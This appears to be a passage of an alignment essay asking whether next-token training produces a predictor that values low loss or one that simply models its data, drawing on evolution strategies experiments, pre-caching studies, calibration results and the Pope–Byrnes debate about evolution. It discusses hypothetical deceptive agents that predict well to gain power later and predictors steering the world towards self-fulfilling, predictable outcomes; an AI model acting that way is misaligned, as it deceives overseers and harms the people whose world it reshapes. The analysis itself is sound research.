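*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proved that in large networks the average update approaches the true gradient if the noise shrinks faster than 1/√*d* as the number of weights *d* grows. It also introduced EGGROLL, which makes the method much faster by using noise with a simpler structure. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) showed that EGGROLL's average update recovers the gradient exactly for quadratic objectives.

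The averages are accurate, but individual estimates are extremely poor. Ma and colleagues considered an estimate from a single random direction, which compares the loss after a small step forwards and a small step back. Its expected alignment with the true gradient, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, is about

√(2/(*πd*)).

This is 0.009 for a network with 7,489 weights and 0.00004 for one with 355 million. When Ma and colleagues trained a model of the larger size this way, its loss stopped falling at about 8.5 nats, while training with AdamW brought it below 3.0 in the same number of steps. A loss of 8.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 4,900 for the correct token, compared with 1 in 20 for a loss of 3.0.

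More copies give a better estimate. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small recurrent language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 copies per update, and reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text. A transformer trained by backpropagation reached 3.58. The comparison was uneven because the two models had different designs and the transformer used plain gradient descent, which usually works less well on transformers than AdamW does.

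Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, explain why size is such an obstacle. With *n* random directions, the expected squared error of the estimate, relative to the squared size of the true gradient, is roughly

(*d* − 1)/*n*.

With 8 million weights and 64 directions, the squared error is about 125,000 times as large as the squared gradient. Adding directions reduces the error but leaves time for fewer updates. With 8.44 million weights and about 150 hours of GPU computing, runs with 64, 256 and 1,024 directions ended with losses of 2.00, 2.11 and 2.00 nats per byte. EGGROLL reached 2.21. The best result, 1.76, came from splitting the model into two halves and training them separately on different kinds of text, so that noise in one half could not obscure the other's score.

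Evolution strategies work much better on models that have already learned to predict text. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used only 30 copies per update to adjust every weight in models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. The task was to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Accuracy rose by 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with 21.4 for the best reinforcement learning method they tried. They suggest that so few copies may be enough because adapting a trained model requires changes in relatively few directions. Kaya and Hashemi have since used evolution strategies on models with up to 14 billion weights.

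These experiments support treating selection and gradient descent as different in degree. But the difference is enormous when a large network learns to predict text from scratch, and this is the stage that matters for a predictor's values.

### Whether denser feedback favours valuing the objective

The case for a loss-valuing predictor starts with how quickly training corrects a crude proxy. Suppose a network's preference for some kind of word lowers the probability of "harbour" in the example from 0.25 to 0.20. The loss immediately rises by ln(0.25/0.20), or 0.22 nats, and the next update adjusts the weights to counteract whatever caused the rise. The same preference will cause errors in many other sentences, and each error adds to the correction.

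Selection is much less sensitive than training. In a breeding population of 10,000, chance usually outweighs selection on a trait that changes reproduction by much less than 1 part in 10,000. A human motive could therefore survive indefinitely even if it led to slightly less reproduction than caring about fitness would. On this argument, if training removes even slightly inaccurate proxies, whatever a predictor values must be very close to low loss.

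That inference is reasonable if the predictor values something. But once training had removed the liking for certain words, the network might predict words in the right proportions without any desire for low loss.

Dense feedback also removes one reason for having proxies. The simulated agents of Singh and colleagues benefited from a dislike of thirst because their lives were too short to learn from food alone. Backpropagation gives a predictor's weights a usable correction from the start of training, so the predictor has less need for an internal proxy. It also has less need for an internal desire for low loss, which would guide improvements that training already makes directly.

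The case for expecting a predictor that just models its data is that a desire for low loss would add extra steps to forecasting. The gradient directly corrects errors in the forecasting machinery, so the desire isn't needed.

If a part of the network has no effect on the loss, its gradient is zero, so the gradient does not penalise the extra steps merely for being unnecessary. That part can still disappear. The network has limited capacity, so the gradient will change the part if using it for something else would improve predictions. Weight decay, a feature of AdamW, also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a weight that received no gradient would lose 0.003% of its value per update. After 100,000 updates, only about 5% of it would remain.

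This suggests how training could remove unused machinery, as Mallen's argument about schemers requires. But it applies only to machinery that doesn't help predict any token. A part of the network that represents the concept of loss could survive because it helps predict machine learning textbooks. Machinery can also be useful without helping to predict the next token, because gradients reach earlier computation that later predictions use.

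A desire for low loss might also be useful if it acted as a general signal that made a network use more of its knowledge whenever a prediction was difficult. Such a signal could help with nearly every kind of text, so training would strengthen it far more often than a rule about ships. Someone might describe it as trying to predict well. If it also led the network to look for other ways of lowering its loss, it would be part of a loss-valuing predictor. However, training on fixed text would reward only the part that improved predictions, and a signal that responds to difficulty need not represent loss as a goal.

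The inference that training produces a predictor that models the data is therefore stronger. It relies on how the updates work, and it is consistent with Turner's view that training strengthens useful computations without necessarily creating a desire for the score. The opposite inference has to assume that the predictor wants something, then use dense feedback to narrow down what. Dense feedback does weaken the claim that a predictor will pursue crude proxies as humans do, because one of the main reasons humans pursue them is largely absent from its training.

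Neither inference is proof. Researchers do not know how much extra machinery a large network would need to have a desire for low loss. It might need little if most of the parts already existed for other purposes. Weight decay is also slow, and developers can switch it off.

### What a matched comparison could show

The most direct test would be to train two networks of the same design on the same text, one with backpropagation and one with an evolution strategy, until they reached the same loss. Researchers would then give both networks a way to lower their loss without predicting better, and see whether either used it.

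Fine-tuning experiments show why equal scores would not make the networks equivalent. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights to give short answers, rewarding it only for how closely an answer's length matched that of the shortest correct answer. If the shortest correct answer is "Red", any three characters earn the full reward. The model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when there was little or no penalty for departing from the original model. The model trained with the evolution strategy earned similar rewards without producing such strings.

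The experiment does not show that sparse feedback protects against proxies. Meaningless symbols of the right length fully satisfy the stated reward, so a network that produces them has failed to do what the researchers wanted, but it has not learned a proxy for the reward. Both methods also scored whole answers, so the experiment did not compare sparse feedback with the token-by-token feedback of prediction training. Qiu and colleagues think the evolution strategy did better because it rewards many similar networks together. A trick that works only for one exact set of weights will score badly on average.

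Other work also finds differences that the score doesn't capture. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares evolution strategies with GRPO in models that reach similar accuracy. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that evolution strategies can make a model lose abilities it already had. A careful test would therefore need to check that the two networks had similar general abilities as well as the same loss.

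With small mutations and very many copies, theory predicts that an evolution strategy's updates will closely follow the gradient, so the network it trains should be similar to the one trained by backpropagation. Similar networks would show that a single score per copy can produce the same values as backpropagation, but not whether natural selection would. To learn about sparse feedback, researchers would have to vary the number of copies, the size of the mutations and the amount of text used to compute each score, while still training every network to the same loss.

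The current obstacle is scale. The networks that Chaubard and colleagues trained from scratch had about 8 million weights and predicted text one byte at a time. A network like that is very unlikely to have a concept of its own loss, so if it didn't use an opportunity to lower its loss by other means, it may simply not have recognised the opportunity. Models large enough to recognise one have all learned to predict text through backpropagation, so evolution strategies could only change whatever values that training had already given them.

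## Loss computed on the network's own outputs

When a red squirrel adopts an orphan, the effect on her inclusive fitness depends on whether the orphan is a relative and on how many of the young survive until spring. Her behaviour affects that result, but so do the weather, the food supply and other animals. Next-token loss depends only on the probabilities the network outputs and on the token that comes next, which the network cannot affect under teacher forcing.

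Sweetness is a proxy for nourishment, but the two are different properties of food, so a manufacturer can supply one without the other. The nearest equivalent proxy for a predictor is accurate forecasting, but on fixed text a predictor cannot have accurate forecasts without low loss, or the reverse, because the two are mathematically linked.

### Why accurate forecasts have the lowest expected loss

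Suppose that, among texts with the same beginning, token *i* comes next with true probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the network gives it probability *q*<sub>*i*</sub>. The network's expected loss is −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *q*<sub>*i*</sub>. If it output the true probabilities, its expected loss would be −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>. The first minus the second is

−Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln(*q*<sub>*i*</sub>/*p*<sub>*i*</sub>).

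For any positive number *x*, ln *x* is at most *x* − 1, and the two are equal only when *x* is 1. Substituting *q*<sub>*i*</sub>/*p*<sub>*i*</sub> for *x* shows that the difference is at least

−Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*q*<sub>*i*</sub>/*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − 1) = Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> − Σ *q*<sub>*i*</sub>.

The sums cover the tokens that can come next, so the *p*<sub>*i*</sub> add up to 1 and the *q*<sub>*i*</sub> to no more than 1. The difference is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if every *q*<sub>*i*</sub> equals *p*<sub>*i*</sub>.

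Statisticians call this difference the KL divergence. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the same relationship as an identity, in which expected loss equals the entropy of the true distribution, which no forecast can reduce, plus the KL divergence between the truth and the forecast. For "The ship left the", the entropy was about 1.21 nats. A network that gave each of the four words a probability of 0.25 would have a loss of 1.39 nats, and the extra 0.18 nats, the KL divergence, would come from its inaccurate forecast.

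The "true" probabilities here are the frequencies in the training text. If a passage appears there a thousand times, the best prediction partway through it may be close to reciting the rest.

The proof also applies to whole documents, because the losses on a document's tokens add up to the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the document.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider what a very capable language model might be like inside. They rule out an agent that pursues a proxy such as grammatical correctness, because it would eventually predict less well than a system that was actually predicting. They keep several other candidates: an agent that minimises its loss, a deceptive agent that predicts well in order to gain power later, and systems that simply infer what text comes next. All of these could output the same probabilities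 during training, so we cannot use the proof to determine which of them a network is.

Hubinger and colleagues do offer a reason to favour some of the candidates. They argue that once a network has a good model of the world, the further goal of minimising loss "should be almost trivial to encode", while a goal like satisfying human preferences would need a much longer description. A predictor is therefore less likely than other AI systems to end up with some simpler goal and predict well only as a means to it. However, they use this argument to compare honest prediction with deception, and for that purpose they group loss-minimising agents with models that merely infer the next token, so it does not help us choose between a loss-valuing predictor and a data-modelling one.

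### A fork in the text

A text might reach a point where it can continue in two ways. In 90% of cases, the next 100 tokens are original prose, on which even the best forecaster has a loss of 2 nats per token, or 200 nats in total. In the other 10%, the next 100 tokens are a standard legal notice, on which its loss is only 0.1 nats per token, or 10 nats in total.

A predictor might put extra probability on the notice because the notice is easier to predict. The table gives the expected results in nats.

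| Probability given to the notice | Loss at the fork in training | Loss on the next 100 tokens in training | Loss on the next 100 tokens if the network writes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (accurate) | 0.325 | 181 | 181 |
| 11% | 0.326 | 181 | 179.1 |
| 99% | 4.146 | 181 | 11.9 |

Giving the notice a probability of 99% raises the expected loss at the fork from about 0.33 nats to 4.15. It doesn't reduce the loss on later tokens, because the training text continues with prose 90% of the time whatever the network outputs. The next update would correct the mistake by sharply lowering the notice's raw score, whose average gradient is the predicted probability minus the actual frequency, or 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89.

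If the network is writing the text, its probabilities determine which branch comes next. Each time it writes the notice instead of the prose, it would avoid 190 nats of loss if a program were calculating the loss.

Raising the network's probability for the notice from 10% to 11% adds only about 0.0005 nats to the training loss at the fork, although it would lower the loss by 1.9 nats on average if the network were writing the text. Training therefore corrects slight steering much more weakly than strong steering. But the correction is always towards accurate probabilities, and on fixed text steering has no benefit that would counteract it.

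So a network that steered would have to forecast accurately when reading human text and favour easily predicted continuations when writing its own, and it would have to tell the two situations apart. Some predictors that value low loss would not steer even if they could do this. Hubinger and colleagues point out that no correct next token exists after training has ended, so an agent minimising its training loss needs some way to define one. They suggest that it would use whatever the token would be if it were still in training. Such an agent would treat the text as fixed even while writing it, and would keep forecasting accurately.

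### Predictors that influence what they predict

Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a company with a machine that can forecast almost anything. An intern worries that people will act on the forecasts. Several forecasts might then each come true if announced, and the machine would have to choose between them. A mathematician replies that the learning algorithm only adjusts outputs to be more like past observations, whereas reinforcement learning would look for outputs that earned more reward. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders can profit from causing events that nobody else expects. Demski does not confidently endorse any of the characters' views.

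Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts share prices. If it predicts a fall, investors may sell in response, which makes prices fall. Suppose prices have a 95% chance of falling when the model announces a chance above 50%, and a 40% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 40% and 95% would then both be accurate, but their expected losses would be 0.67 and 0.20 nats, so a predictor that valued low loss would announce 95%.

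It would do so even if it were optimising only this one forecast. Researchers call a predictor myopic if it makes each output the best possible prediction, rather than a worse one that would make later predictions easier. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a myopic predictor which maximises its accuracy still has an incentive to choose whichever self-fulfilling forecast makes the outcome most certain. They consider this dangerous because highly predictable worlds are generally not good ones, since dead people, for instance, are easier to predict than living ones.

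We can check the mathematician's reply with the same numbers. Suppose the company repeatedly retrains the model on what prices did. If the model starts by forecasting 30%, prices fall 40% of the time, so retraining moves its forecast to 40%, where it stays. If it starts at 60%, it ends up at 95%. Both final forecasts are accurate, and the starting point determines which one the model reaches. The lower loss of the 95% forecast makes no difference, because the gradient treats the outcome as given and leaves out the forecast's effect on it. The result could be different if some outer process selected whole models by how well their forecasts turned out.

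A predictor trained on historical text gets even less guidance. Hubinger and colleagues observe that its predictions never influenced that text, so training gives it no incentive to account for such influence. But training also gives it no incentive to ignore influence, because the data contain no cases where a prediction should have influenced the world and did not. How the network behaves when people start acting on its forecasts therefore depends on how it generalises.

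Self-fulfilling forecasts could also come from a predictor that does not value low loss. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a predictor with only a crude picture of itself, as a device whose predictions always seem to come true. If such a predictor considered a forecast, it might treat its own reliability as evidence for that outcome. To tell whether it valued low loss, we would need to test whether it consistently chose the more certain of two self-fulfilling forecasts, even when it considered the less certain one first.

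### Preparing for later tokens

Carlsmith pointed out that training also encourages a transformer to prepare for predicting later tokens, which it can do without changing those tokens. The network's internal activity at one position (its hidden state) is available to the computations at every later position. Since the network can do only limited computation at each position, this preparation may make its current prediction slightly worse.

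Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tried to measure how much networks engage in pre-caching, which is computing something for later use that is irrelevant to the current prediction. The alternative explanation, which they call breadcrumbs, is that the features most useful for the current token also happen to be the most useful later. To separate the two, they trained some networks myopically. The loss at one position could not send corrections back into the hidden states at earlier positions, so training did not encourage pre-caching in these networks.

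They first built a task that rewards preparation. At each position the network received a random number and a switch. When the switch was off, the correct answer was the number itself. When it was on, the answer was a sum of ten sines, one for each of the previous ten numbers. A small network could do this well only if it computed each sine when the number arrived, before knowing whether it would be needed. With the switch on 30% of the time, ordinary training reached an error of 0.003 and myopic training reached 1.03. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. The researchers also found the sines in the ordinary network's hidden states at the positions where the numbers had arrived.

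The difference was much smaller with ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained networks of 124 million weights with the design of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, using 4.6 million text sequences of up to 64 tokens.

| Network | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Focused on the current token, with past hidden states supplied by the ordinary network | 3.26 |
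| Hidden states at earlier positions blocked | 5.33 |

Myopic training raised the loss by 0.12 nats, while removing all access to earlier hidden states raised it by more than 2. Most of what the network passed forward was therefore information it had already computed for its current predictions. Comparison with the third network suggests that preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary network's loss on the current token by only about 0.02 nats. But pre-caching became more important as models grew, and among Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, it was no longer negligible at the largest size. Those runs started from models already trained in the ordinary way, so they were a less direct test.

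Later studies suggest that the amount of preparation depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed the hidden states of small models into short codes and measured how much information the codes carried about upcoming tokens. On text generated from an artificial grammar, most of the information was about the next few tokens, and the amount declined steadily for later ones. On a path-finding task, the hidden states carried a comparatively large amount of information about tokens further ahead, even in models trained only on next-token prediction.

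*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google. The researchers trained a linear map to guess a token up to five places ahead from the current hidden state, and checked which of the model's internal features the map used. Features associated with pre-caching contributed less than features that directly served the current prediction. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation for a larger model, though a linear map could miss preparation that the network stores in a more complicated form.

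A network may also need to consider later words to predict the current one. In the comments on *Steering Behaviour*, a 2022 LessWrong post about testing language models, gwern gave GPT-3, an early large language model, a description of a fierce, orange, striped predator from India at a zoo, and the model preferred "a" as the next word, as in "a tiger". For a description of an orangutan, it split its probability 55 to 45 between "a" and "an". Writers use both with "orangutan", so the split may have been a reasonable forecast. *Steering Behaviour* replied in the comments that looking ahead in this way still serves the prediction of the next token. It would be different if the network gave "an" the wrong probability to do better on the word after it.

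None of these experiments found a network sacrificing accuracy to make the text easier to predict. Pre-caching better prepares a network for the text, which would help a data-modelling predictor as much as a loss-valuing one. But it shows that next-token training can produce mechanisms that improve later predictions while making the current one slightly worse. If a predictor did come to value low loss over a whole document, some of the mechanisms for pursuing it might already exist.

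### Knowing the expected loss and wanting to lower it

To forecast well, a network often has to keep track of uncertainty. Suppose a text is equally likely to be by either of two authors, and the first would use "harbour" as the next word 40% of the time and the second 10%. The best forecast for "harbour" is then 25%. If "harbour" does appear, the probability that the first author wrote the text rises to 80%, and when the same choice of words comes up again, the best forecast for "harbour" is 34%. The probabilities of the two authors make up a belief state, which contains everything from the earlier text that matters for predicting the rest.

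*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports an experiment on this. The researchers trained a transformer on sequences from a simple artificial process with its own hidden states, so that they could calculate the ideal belief state after any sequence. The process has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and together the points form a fractal. The researchers looked for a linear projection of the network's internal activity that would match the calculated points, and found one that closely resembled the fractal. The match was better in networks with lower loss.

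The network received no labels for the hidden states and learned to track them only because doing so helped it predict. We would expect this of a data-modelling predictor, but a loss-valuing predictor would need the same information.

If a network outputs probabilities *q*<sub>*i*</sub>, its expected loss under those probabilities is their entropy, −Σ *q*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *q*<sub>*i*</sub>, which measures the network's uncertainty. This entropy matches the actual loss on average if the network is suitably calibrated. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) define a model as calibrated for generated text when the average entropy of its own writing equals its average loss on human writing.

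Anyone who knows the network's probabilities can therefore calculate the expected loss from them, but the network may not perform this calculation itself. Similarly, a person can know the lengths of a rectangle's sides without having worked out its diagonal. A network might have an internal quantity that rises and falls with its entropy, since a measure of how hard a passage is could help it combine several sources of evidence. Researchers could then read the expected loss from that quantity.

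Even that would not make the network value low loss. A seismologist may accurately estimate how many people an earthquake will kill without wanting the number to be high or low for the sake of the forecast. To value low loss, a network would have to favour outputs because it estimated that they would lead to a lower loss. At the fork, a data-modelling predictor could represent the prose as leading to a loss of 200 nats and the notice to a loss of 10, and still give them probabilities of 90% and 10%. A network that was writing its own text and valued low loss would have a reason to shift those probabilities towards the notice.

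During training, a predictor could lower its loss by managing one thing, its own computation. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a competent predictor cannot model the whole world in equal detail, so it will probably need some machinery for deciding what to concentrate on. An estimate of expected loss would be a natural guide. They worry that such a network might come to treat the outside world as another resource for making predictions. This is a better argument for a loss-valuing predictor than the closeness of loss to output alone, because here representing expected loss would help the network predict during training. But it would help only by guiding computation inside the network, and training never rewards the network for extending this management to the text or the world.

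I would therefore expect this difference from evolution to favour a data-modelling predictor.

Unlike an animal, a predictor in training cannot act on its surroundings, and training penalises it for outputting probabilities that would make sense only if it could change the text. Because the loss is computed directly from the predictor's outputs, low loss is a plausible goal for a predictor that has goals, but this does not make the predictor more likely to have goals.

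### Whether base models steer towards predictable text

A base model is a predictor that has had no fine-tuning. If base models steered towards predictable text, their own writing should be easier for them to predict than comparable human writing. Cao and colleagues made nearly this comparison, although they were studying calibration. They used models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion weights. Each model continued a human-written Wikipedia passage, story or programming solution after receiving 128 tokens of it, along with any writing prompt or coding problem. The researchers used 5,000 examples of each kind and limited the continuations to 1,024 tokens.

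They compared a model's entropy at each position in its own text with its loss at the same position in human text. The loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. The entropy was higher and kept rising, which means the models became less certain of the next token as their own text went on. Steering toward predictable text would have lowered the entropy instead.

Larger models did little better on ordinary prose. Cao and colleagues estimate that the gap shrinks so slowly that reducing it to a tenth could take about 10 billion times as much data. They attribute this to accumulating errors. A model occasionally writes a rare token, which leaves it in an unfamiliar context where it makes further mistakes. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions lowered their entropy, and in the largest models it fell below their loss on human text. Predictable writing from a finished chatbot is therefore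 poor evidence about what prediction training produced.

These results are evidence against a strong tendency to steer, but accumulating errors could hide a weak one. The models also had no particular reason to recognise that they were writing the text themselves, and a predictor that valued low loss would not have steered if it believed it was still in training.

*Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) appears to point the other way, since it found that text from language models had lower entropy per word than natural American speech. But the text came through two online services, and the paper did not show that the models were base models. It also compared the text with speech on other subjects, not with human continuations of the same passages. The lower entropy could come from fine-tuning or from the difference between writing and speech.

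A correction that Cao and colleagues propose for the rising entropy shows why even a real preference for predictable text would be hard to interpret. It changes each token's probability *p* to a new value proportional to

*p*<sup>1+*α*</sup> *e*<sup>−*αH*</sup>,

where *H* is the total entropy the model expects in the rest of the text after that token, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. At the fork, *H* is 200 nats for the prose and 10 for the notice. An *α* of only 0.01 would raise the probability of the notice from 10% to about 42%.

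This looks almost exactly like steering, but the procedure chooses *α* to minimise the loss on human text. For a perfect forecaster the best *α* is zero, as the proof requires. If a model's own writing is too unpredictable, a positive *α* can lower the loss, because the model has been giving too much probability to tokens that lead to confusion. The full procedure is impractical, and its guarantee assumes that another model can learn to predict future entropy accurately. But it means that training could give an imperfect data-modelling predictor a slight preference for predictable continuations, as a correction for its own errors.

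*Steering Behaviour* tested for a different kind of steering by giving models more than 1,000 prompts that asked for a random choice between two answers, labelled A and B. One of the answers was often offensive or false. On average, the base GPT-3 models gave the two labels nearly equal probability, while three of four fine-tuned models gave the toxic answer less. As the authors later realised, a model could do this without looking ahead if it had learned to avoid any label that appeared next to toxic text. The experiment also did not measure whether either answer was easier to predict.

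One commenter on the post suggested a test much closer to the fork, using tokens that are rare in the training text but are followed by very predictable text. Nobody seems to have published such a test on base models. Researchers could train a network on text with many forks of known proportions, then compare its probabilities when it reads human text, when it continues its own text, and when it continues text labelled as another model's. The third case is needed because a data-modelling predictor might have learned that AI-written text tends to be repetitive, and would then favour the easy branch for any AI author, whereas a loss-valuing predictor would have a reason to favour it more when the author was itself.

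## Lifetime learning and its possible counterparts in a predictor

Human values formed in two stages: natural selection shaped the brain's reward systems, and then each person learned what to want. If that learning caused the gap between fitness and human values, we have less reason to expect a similar gap from a single-stage process.

A trained network learns from the text it is reading, and developers choose which networks to keep. Either could add a second level to next-token training, which otherwise looks like a single-stage process.

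### What a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which takes one of four forms and so holds two bits, for a total of about 775 megabytes. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares the genome with the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which has more than 100 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells). Storing one bit about each synapse would take 12.5 terabytes, roughly 16,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome can therefore contain rules for growing a brain but not a list of an adult brain's connections, a limit the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called the genomic bottleneck.

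Byrnes concludes that people learn almost all their knowledge during their lives. He later added a correction, because the number of synapses is not the same as the amount of information they store. For example, a perfectly regular grid of 100 trillion synapses would store none. He thinks the conclusion holds even under very cautious assumptions about how much information synapses store.

The bottleneck affects values because a genome cannot easily refer to something the brain has not yet learned about. Genes can build a sugar detector on the tongue and connect it to a reward signal. A desire for fitness would require a concept of fitness, and no sense organ detects fitness. The limit may not be absolute, since one commenter on Pope's 2023 post thinks genomes plausibly encode some high-level concepts, such as that of a snake. But snakes, unlike fitness, have a recognisable shape.

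A language model also develops from something much smaller than itself. The program that trains one may be only a few thousand lines long, while the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. But the program contains the formula for next-token loss, which fits in a line or two, and uses it to adjust every weight. Natural selection could not put the formula for fitness into a genome for the brain to learn from.

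### Training as a lifetime

Byrnes matches the genome to the training program, not to the weights. His example is an AI that plays Pac-Man, but the comparison works equally well for a predictor.

| Human intelligence | Next-token training |
|---|---|
| Genome | Code for training and running the network |
| Learning during a lifetime | The training run |
| How an adult thinks and acts | What the trained network does |
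| Evolution | Engineers writing and revising the code |

Byrnes was mainly arguing about how people will build very capable AI, and he had no idea whether this route would make AI safer. Pope, rather than Byrnes, concludes that the near-total gap between fitness and human values is an easily predicted result of having two levels, so it gives no reason to expect a similar gap in AI training.

Pope also objects to the common description of humans as a system that evolution trained in ancient Africa and then released into the modern world. Every brain starts learning afresh, so ancient and modern people come from separate training runs on different data. A child who grows up with ice cream has learned from ice cream directly. A predictor given unfamiliar text after training differs because its weights come only from the old data.

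This is a good objection to using ice cream as a model of what happens when an AI leaves training, but it only concerns the difference between ancient and modern behaviour. Ancient people did not aim at fitness either, and Pope has to explain that by the fact that evolution and lifetime learning are separate levels.

Pope argues that to repeat the human case, an AI developer would have to create an inner learner whose own training signal leaves out the intended values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and never intervene in what it learns. Pope compares this to fitting cars with landmines for hubcaps. Researchers have tried milder two-level methods. One used 10 to 40 times more computing on its inner loop, but later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of that computing.

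### Whether the human case is still evidence

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, rejects the claim that evolution provides no evidence about AI. Mowshowitz argues that if humans had turned out to strive consciously for genetic fitness, and civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, it would have been crazy not to change our beliefs about AI. What actually happened must therefore count as evidence too.

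The logic is sound, but the two possible observations need not be equally informative. Suppose we start out thinking that training objectives are equally likely to be hard or easy to instil as values. Because ancestral humans had no concept of fitness, a mismatch was likely either way, say 95% if objectives are hard to instil and 90% if they are easy. Observing the mismatch then raises the probability that they are hard to instil from 50% to only 51%. If humans had valued fitness, that probability would have dropped to 33%. So Mowshowitz is right that the human case is evidence, but it is very weak evidence if Pope has identified the right mechanism.

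Mowshowitz also doubts that Pope's argument should reassure anyone. If each person is a fresh system, human values depend on the details of the inner learning process and the data it receives. An AI's values would then depend on the details of its training, and developers keep changing those. This is a reasonable worry about AI in general, but for a predictor at least one important detail, the formula for the loss, stays the same.

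Byrnes returned to the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training for us to draw detailed lessons from it, and he uses a story instead. Ev is an intelligent designer with limited foresight who wants humans to have high fitness. She gives them a learning algorithm and innate drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sugar. She tests the design in Africa 100,000 years ago and then leaves. When she returns, people are exploring imaginary landscapes in video games and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

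The story contains no natural selection, but people still end up with interests that their designer did not expect, so removing evolution from the analogy does not remove the problem. However, Ev could not make fitness an explicit goal and had to rely on drives that usually served it, whereas the engineers who train a predictor put next-token loss itself into the program. Ev's situation is closer to that of developers who want a helpful assistant and have to reward something that only tends to accompany helpfulness.

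*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) tries to reconcile Pope and Byrnes by focusing on Ev's absence. On this account, the danger depends on how closely an outer process supervises the learning inside it, not on whether there are generations. By that standard, a predictor in training and humanity are at opposite extremes, because the training program checks the predictor's output at every token.

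### Whether people value their own learning signals

If training resembles a human lifetime, next-token loss corresponds to whatever drives learning in the brain. Pope takes this to be a combination of prediction error and reward. We can then ask whether people value those things for their own sake.

People mostly do not seem to want reward or low prediction error for its own sake. Byrnes says he does not want to take cocaine, and argues that any theory of learning that predicts he does must be wrong. Someone who cared only about keeping prediction error low could sit in a dark, silent room, where almost nothing unexpected happens. Few people choose to live like that, and many pay to see films because they cannot guess the ending.

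Some evidence points the other way. People do become addicted to drugs that act on the brain's reward system, and Byrnes thinks that culture tends to drift towards things that stimulate our innate drives more directly, such as video games and virtual friends. But a person can want pleasure without wanting the signal that changes the connections in their brain, and most people have never heard of that signal.

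Comparing training with a lifetime therefore does not support the idea that a predictor would value low loss. It replaces one case of a mismatch, in a species, with billions of cases in individual people. Those cases are not fully independent, because people share much the same reward system, but they support the same conclusion. The comparison Pope prefers is thus a better reason to doubt that networks value their training objective than the poor one Pope's argument removes.

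The comparison also weakens the claim that a predictor would value something else. Byrnes describes the brain as having one system that learns to model the world and chooses actions that lead to high reward, and another that calculates the reward. On his account, our most cherished values ultimately come from innate drives, such as those behind friendship. A predictor does something like the modelling, but its training contains no separate system that rewards it for food, company or anything else. If human wants depend on such a system, the comparison favours the view that a predictor would just model its data.

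### Learning from the text

Given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a language model will often supply the French for the fourth, although its weights have not changed. This is called in-context learning. It happens much faster than training, and it is the obvious candidate for a second level of learning in a predictor.

Byrnes discussed this possibility in 2021, using GPT-3 as a partial example. Training stores information in the weights, while the trained network stores what it picks up from a text in its temporary internal activity. He also asked why training would ever produce a good learner. If the task is to read a biology textbook and answer questions, a network that already knows biology will do better from the start, so training would seem to favour knowledge over the ability to learn.

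For ordinary text, part of the answer is that much of what helps predict a document appears only in that document. For example, earlier training cannot store the names of the characters in a novel the network has not seen.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how a single forward pass can contain a step of learning. Suppose the input is a list of number pairs (*x*, *y*), followed by a new *x* whose *y* the network must supply. One way to do this is to fit a rule *y* = *wx*. We start with *w* = 0 and take one step of gradient descent on half the average squared error over the *N* pairs. With a step size of *η*, this gives

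*w* = (*η*/*N*) Σ *x*<sub>*i*</sub>*y*<sub>*i*</sub>,

so the prediction for the new input is

(*η*/*N*) Σ *y*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>new</sub>).

An attention layer, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier positions, can compute this sum without calculating *w*. It multiplies the new input by each earlier *x* and the matching *y*, then adds up the products. If the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and *η* is 0.4, the answer is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, as the rule *y* = 2*x* would give.

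The researchers then checked whether training would find this solution. They trained a simplified attention layer on problems of this kind, usually with ten input numbers per example and a new rule for each problem. The trained layer performed identically to one step of gradient descent. Mixing its weights with the weights the researchers had worked out by hand did not change its performance, which suggests that training had found essentially the same solution.

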